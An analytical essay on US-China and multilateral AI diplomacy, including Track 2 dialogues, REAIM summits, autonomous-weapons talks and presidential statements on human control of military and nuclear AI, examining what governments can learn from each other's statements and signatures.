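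Guest and colleagues think a readout could also help if American and Chinese developers each believe that the other will ignore safety. That belief may lead both to do less on safety than they would like, and a joint statement can show them that it is at least partly wrong. But if the statement contains only points of agreement, a government can't learn from it which proposals the other side's experts refused to endorse.

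Inviting people from third countries may also tilt a meeting towards the United States. Guest and colleagues looked at the ten countries that produced the most AI research and found that, apart from the United States and China, all but India were clear American allies. Organisers can look for experts from countries closer to China, but may then have fewer guests with the relevant technical background.

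Their advice includes making sure participants understand how little influence a colleague may have at home, so that nobody feels betrayed when an institution acts against its own expert's views. This would also stop a foreign government from mistaking an expert's opinion for a promise. They also describe a negotiation in which each side waited for the other to move first, because each thought its own politics was messy and the other's orderly. A facilitator broke the deadlock by pointing this out. A government that believes its rival has a single, settled plan could learn from such an exchange that the rival's politics is messy too.

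### Risks to the participants and to safety

Guest and colleagues warn that if a dialogue is badly run, critics may accuse participants of helping an adversary, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. If fear of this keeps sceptical or ambitious people away, those who come will be unusually friendly to the other side, and foreign listeners will underestimate how much opposition a proposal would face. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting some people who are hostile to the other country and some who are friendly to it, mainly to protect the meeting's reputation, but this would also give listeners a more representative sample of views.

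They also worry that experts may share knowledge that helps others build more powerful AI. That could speed up development and increase the number of groups able to build dangerous systems, and it would make employers less willing to let their staff attend. Their remedies include inviting people who will follow rules against sharing technical details, and discussing concepts rather than current engineering work. These limits may also prevent participants from explaining why a safety measure is too expensive or impossible to check, even though such explanations would help a government understand the other side's objections.

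The danger may be small because, as Guest and colleagues point out, researchers who want to share such knowledge can already publish it. A subtler problem is that vivid discussions of AI's dangers can persuade people that AI will be very powerful, and make them more eager to get it first than to make it safe. Guest and colleagues therefore advise organisers to avoid spending much time on military uses.

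### Did governments learn anything from these meetings?

Supporters make large claims for Track 2. A 2024 China-US Focus article, for example, said that unofficial AI dialogues had laid an important foundation for the official talks. But the two governments could have decided to talk for many other reasons. In 2026 Xiao Qian, who helps to run the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, made the more modest claim that the exchanges reduce misunderstanding.

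Senior Chinese officials heard from foreign experts in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, also met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen encouraged the experts to work together more closely. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that Hinton later told a vice minister of science and technology that AI must remain under human control. Xi had already been saying the same since 2023. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, thinks Hinton probably went into more detail in private, but notes that the official readouts don't identify which dangers they discussed.

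The evidence of influence on Chinese research is somewhat stronger. In the same month, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the most serious AI risks. Its red lines and early warnings cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, deception and self-replication. These overlap heavily with the red lines that IDAIS participants had proposed in Beijing 16 months earlier, and the lab's researchers and Concordia AI's chief executive had taken part in IDAIS meetings. But Western companies had published similar frameworks, so the lab could have taken the categories from those instead. A research institute's framework also does not commit the government to anything.

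The October 2025 dialogue may be another case. Its participants recommended official talks focused on compatible testing methods, and Bessent later expected the new US-China dialogue to include an exchange of such methods. Officials may have taken the idea from the recommendations, but testing methods are also an obvious subject for such talks.

The published accounts of these meetings do not identify any official who, in 2025 or 2026, learned something from a meeting or changed a proposal because of it. This is weak evidence that Track 2 is ineffective, because participants brief officials privately and officials rarely reveal where they got an idea. An unusual proposal, such as the sealed stations of 1962, is easier to trace. The most distinctive idea from October 2025 was probably that the two governments should promise not to attack each other's AI data centres. Neither government mentioned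 it in its public accounts of the 2026 summits.

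## Do governments reveal less when military advantage is at stake?

Both governments would have found it hard to discuss the details of a promise not to attack AI data centres. Officials would have had to say which sites they most wanted to protect, and a rival could use that list to choose targets. Governments share an interest in avoiding accidents with AI, but the information needed to prevent them can also help an opponent.

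### What disclosure costs

Suppose a government faces a 3% chance each year of an accidental clash with a rival's autonomous weapons, and a clash would do it 500 units of harm (these numbers are invented). Fully explaining how its own weapons choose targets could cut the chance to 1%, which is worth 10 units to it (2% of 500). If the explanation gave away an advantage worth only 4 units, the government should share it. If the rival could use the explanation to defeat those weapons, a loss of 30 units, the government should withhold it, even though both countries would then have more accidents.

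A partial explanation might still be worthwhile. If the government said only which officers must approve an attack, the chance might fall to 2.2%, a gain of 4. The rival would learn little that it could exploit, a loss of perhaps 1.

A government's military rivals usually gain what it loses, so it has more reason both to stay silent and to mislead them. In the Crawford-Sobel model, this means a larger bias and fewer believable messages. High stakes can also make a government talk more, because a weapon can't deter rivals who don't know about it, but a government that wants to deter has reason to exaggerate its capabilities.

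| Subject | Safe to say | Probably withheld | Possible deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident | A drone malfunctioned and nobody ordered an attack | The software fault, which an enemy could trigger | Calling an attack a malfunction |
| Human oversight | Which official approves an autonomous weapon | When commanders may skip the approval | Saying that a person checks every strike, when the person has two seconds to object |
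| Testing | The general method and the minimum standard | Failure rates and what causes them | Giving results from an easy test |
| A lead in capability | That the armed forces use AI in planning | How much faster they can plan | Exaggerating to deter, or understating to avoid alarm |

In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) are fairly hopeful that governments can separate what is safe to share from what is not. They point out that making a model safer and making it more powerful are different kinds of research, so governments could cooperate on safety without giving away what improves performance. The separation works well for a test of whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but less well for a test of hacking ability, because the questions show which attacks the testers think possible. The American security agencies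 drawing up such a hacking test have kept it secret.

### REAIM: fewer signatures on a more specific text

Three forums deal with military AI directly, and the major powers have behaved differently in each.

| Forum | Who takes part | What major powers did | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | Foreign and defence ministries, with companies and researchers | The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts but not the 2026 one; China endorsed only the 2023 text | Who will accept specific principles |
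| Political Declaration on military AI | Governments that choose to endorse it | The United States wrote it; China and Russia have not endorsed it | Who will accept standards that Washington proposed |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | The 128 parties to a UN weapons convention | The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a mandate for binding rules | Who would block a treaty |

At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a call to action. Russia did not take part. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a commitment to 20 principles on 5 February 2026, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Neither the United States nor China signed. The report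 says China did not endorse the two earlier texts either, but at the time Reuters listed China among the countries that endorsed the 2023 call.

None of the three texts is binding, but the 2026 principles were more specific than the other two, and included clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for the people who operate military AI. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the earlier signing example, in which fewer governments sign a specific text but each signature is more informative.

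Several attendees gave a different reason for not signing, which had little to do with weapons. Relations between the United States and its European allies were tense, and some governments hesitated to sign anything jointly while they were unsure how those relations would develop. So a government that didn't sign may have disliked a principle or only wanted to avoid taking sides.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because none wanted to limit itself more than its adversaries did. If he is right, other governments should doubt any promise of restraint made in A Coruña. But many of the principles cover measures, such as testing and training, that a government would want whatever its enemies do, because its army needs weapons that work and operators who understand them. These promises are therefore believable, but they don't show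 what the signatories would give up.

The signatories agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Each government decides for itself what that allows, so a government can share nothing and still claim to comply.

The British signature was more informative than most. The United Kingdom had cited national security when it refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, but it may mainly have wanted to stay close to the United States. In A Coruña it signed a security text that the United States would not sign, which makes its explanation for Paris more believable. In this case, what a government did at a military forum helped clarify what it had said at a civil one.

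### The Political Declaration

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy during the summit in The Hague. The declaration had 47 endorsers in 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024. Endorsers accept that their use of military AI must comply with international law, that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

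The United States' endorsement revealed little because it was already following similar rules. The other endorsements showed that more than 50 governments were willing to adopt standards drafted by the United States, and most of them were already American allies or partners. China's absence could mean that it disliked the standards, the country that drafted them, or both.

The American draft of February 2023 included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed that November did not. This deletion may be the most revealing detail. The officials who negotiated it presumably know who wanted it, but outsiders can tell only that someone had a problem with the nuclear clause.

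An endorsement can also go out of date. The Biden administration wrote the declaration, but the Trump administration later declined to sign a text on the same subject in A Coruña. That refusal did not withdraw the United States from the declaration, so a foreign defence ministry can't assume from the list of endorsers that Washington still holds its 2023 view.

### Autonomous weapons: objecting in the open

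Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The parties take decisions by consensus, so a government that dislikes a text must either accept it or object in front of the others. At a REAIM summit, it can leave without signing or explaining why.

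The parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 that finished early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that, as a compromise, a group of government experts will spend two years drawing up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the compromise a "significant achievement", but the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

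Other governments learned who objected, but less about what the objectors would accept. Diplomats said that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). A government that argues about procedure shows that it wants delay. If Russia had proposed a weaker text instead, other governments could have seen which limits it would accept. Washington and Moscow may also have had different reasons for objecting, as with the two refusals in Paris.

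A long series of meetings can at least reveal what a position means. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a position paper, its delegation defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once started and can learn in ways their makers did not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China was offering to give up little. Someone who heard only the offer would have thought China much more willing to accept limits than it was.

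Ukraine's position is informative for the opposite reason. It is fighting a war in which both sides use weapons with some autonomy, so limits could seriously hurt its war effort. Yet it was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026). Support from a country with no such weapons would be weaker evidence. But Ukraine depends on European governments that favour regulation, and may have wanted to please them.

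The conference was more useful to governments looking for partners than its result suggests, because supporters of a treaty now have a good idea of who agrees with them. Some observers and former officers want these supporters to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single state could block a text. Dissatisfied governments took this route after the parties to the same convention agreed only on weak limits on landmines in 1996, and they negotiated a complete ban the following year.

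Advocates of a binding instrument should be careful how they count their supporters. The Red Cross cited a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states had no vote in Geneva. Some of the others may have backed negotiations without wanting the result to be binding.

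### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

The most prominent statements on military AI have come from presidents rather than conferences. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Commerce, includes the same point in almost the same words.

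The Americans also reported that the presidents had stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This sentence is missing from the commerce ministry's version, but the ministry labels that version an excerpt, so the omission may mean nothing.

In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States and China had never before jointly stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he presented the agreement as a basic principle on which the two governments could build. Other governments learned almost nothing new about the United States from the agreement, because it had published a similar commitment in its 2022 nuclear strategy. China's agreement was more informative because China had not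 previously taken this position alongside Washington.

The agreement also surprised anyone who had inferred China's position from the REAIM summit in Seoul two months earlier, where China declined to endorse a text that included human control of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its mind, he would not speak for the Chinese and said only that the two governments now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier.

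Beijing may not have changed its mind. In Seoul, governments endorsed human involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That would cover early warning and intelligence, whereas in Lima the presidents mentioned only the decision. China may have accepted the narrow wording but disliked the broad one, or it may have refused the Seoul text because of some other passage. Because that text has many clauses, China's refusal to sign it is weak evidence of its position on any one of them.

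Other governments can probably believe that both presidents meant what they said, because neither would want a machine to start a nuclear war. But a government can still have a reason to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. A president who keeps the final decision might still base it on a machine's warning, list of options and estimate of how many minutes remain. The Lima statement does not reveal how much of this automation either country permits.

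China was much less forthcoming about its nuclear arsenal than about the principle that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China lost nothing by sharing the principle, but details of its arsenal might have helped the United States to plan. According to *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, a Reuters report in Asia Financial, Washington had spent months pressing Beijing to talk about nuclear arms, and talks between officials had stalled. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. Beijing had not formally described its arsenal, and Chinese academics told Americans in semi-official meetings that Western assessments were "exaggerations".

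### Trump and Xi on military decisions

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 is harder to interpret, partly because he described it in different ways. In his CNBC interview, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

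These are different commitments. A drone that selects and destroys a single truck would break the first, but probably neither of the others. A person who orders a large attack and lets AI choose the targets would satisfy the last. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, but a foreign defence ministry would need to know which version the presidents discussed, if they discussed any of them that precisely.

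Xi's words in the Chinese readout are compatible with Bessent's account but hardly confirm it, because he had said much the same at the White House in September, as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported. His call for human control, as Global Times reported it, did not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

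That week, after meeting Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi joined him in a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence dates from 1985, and all three countries had endorsed it before. The public learned of the new principle, that humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions, from an interview rather than a written text. There may have been no time to agree on the wording, or Beijing may not have wanted to be held to it.

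American actions are a better guide to American policy than official statements. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. A government can believe in human control without wanting a treaty to enforce it, but other governments could see that Washington was keeping the right to decide for itself what human control means. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills on human responsibility for military AI had not passed. Such a law would constrain commanders, so it would reveal more than anything the presidents said in Shenzhen.

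Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes the second statement, he has a strong reason to interpret the guardrails narrowly.

Less is publicly known about how China's armed forces work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. A human would then be involved in every decision, as Bessent promised, but would contribute very little.

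### Do lessons carry over from one kind of forum to the other?

A government that attends only the civil summits might hope to learn how others would behave in military talks. The table gives a rough test of whether it could, by comparing three civil texts (from Bletchley Park, the Seoul AI summit and Paris) with the nearest REAIM texts (from The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña).

| Government | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
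|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed both | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither |
| China | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither | Endorsed only the civil text |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed both | Endorsed both | Endorsed only the military text |

In seven of the nine cases, the government did the same thing in the civil and military forums. A guess that all three governments would endorse every military text would have been right six times, so knowing what they did at the civil summits added little to predicting what they would do on the military texts. Nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

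The Biden and Trump administrations each treated civilian and military AI texts alike. Biden's endorsed texts of both kinds and Trump's refused both, probably because its dislike of international rules comes from the president and does not depend on which department is represented. When a country's leader sets the position, a technology official's speech can be a fair guide to what a defence official will do.

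There is much less reason to expect this on narrower questions. Defence ministries dominate the military meetings, while technology ministries and science offices are prominent in the civilian ones, and both the Paris statement and the UN Dialogue deliberately exclude military uses. A technology minister who praises human oversight in Paris may not know what rules her country's drone pilots follow. Her government may also apply that principle to hospitals and banks but reject it for air defence, where a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile.

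Civil meetings can also have high military stakes. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to armies as well as banks, and leaders who expect the winner of the AI race to dominate will treat any lead as a military secret. How much governments reveal therefore depends more on the question asked than on whether the forum is civil or military. Members of the safety institutes' network could compare how a model behaves in Telugu without helping an enemy, but they would probably be as guarded as military officials if asked how close their country's best laboratory was to automating its own research.

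### Sharing a little, safely

Confidence-building measures are an attempt to find what a government can safely disclose. During the Cold War, rivals invited observers to military exercises so that nobody would mistake a drill for an invasion, and they exchanged data on troop movements. OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on similar measures for AI, with participants from companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings in August 2023.

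The participants' least demanding suggestions concern procedure. A government could name the officials who must approve a worrying capability, or just say which capabilities need extra approval. It could publish minimum standards for performance, or explain how it tests military systems without describing the systems. The proceedings cite an American defence directive on autonomous weapons as a partial example. Such a rule is more useful than a president's remark about human control because anyone can read it and ask whether a later action complies.

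More ambitious measures include system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and how it performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Governments could also hold joint tests and crisis simulations, or share information about accidents, as the US-China incident channel is meant to allow.

The workshop's participants recorded several objections, some of them serious. A rival usually cannot check a system card because it has no access to the original model. Companies often add safety training before they release a model, so even the public version may differ from the original. A government could therefore exaggerate or hide its strength even in a very detailed system card.

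A government may also refuse to use a measure when it matters. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the People's Liberation Army did not answer a hotline call from the American defence secretary. One explanation in the proceedings is that Chinese officers consider transparency a disadvantage. If so, more hotlines will not help much, because a weaker military power may think uncertainty protects it. Another explanation is that nobody wanted to be blamed for passing on bad news, in which case the two sides could agree in advance on who must answer and what that person is allowed to say.

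Giving governments a reason to cooperate was another unsolved problem. Some participants suggested rewarding cooperative countries with access to shared data, but the United States and China already have plenty of data. Countries that are behind in AI may fear that monitoring would expose their weaknesses. Participants also discussed marking AI-generated images and text so their source could be traced, but governments that use such material to deceive rivals would not want it traced.

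Export-control laws can prevent even willing participants from sharing information. American rules restrict what companies may tell foreigners about certain technologies with military uses, so many laboratories test their models only with information that is not controlled. A foreign partner in a joint test would then learn how a model handles public facts, but might learn nothing about how it handles the dangerous knowledge that worries both governments most.

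Joint testing would make system cards easier to believe, since both sides would see the same model fail or succeed. But according to the proceedings, even a simulation can be difficult to organise where trust is low. Two rivals might do better to start with a fictional accident involving a fictional model, because their officials could show how they would react without revealing what either country has built.
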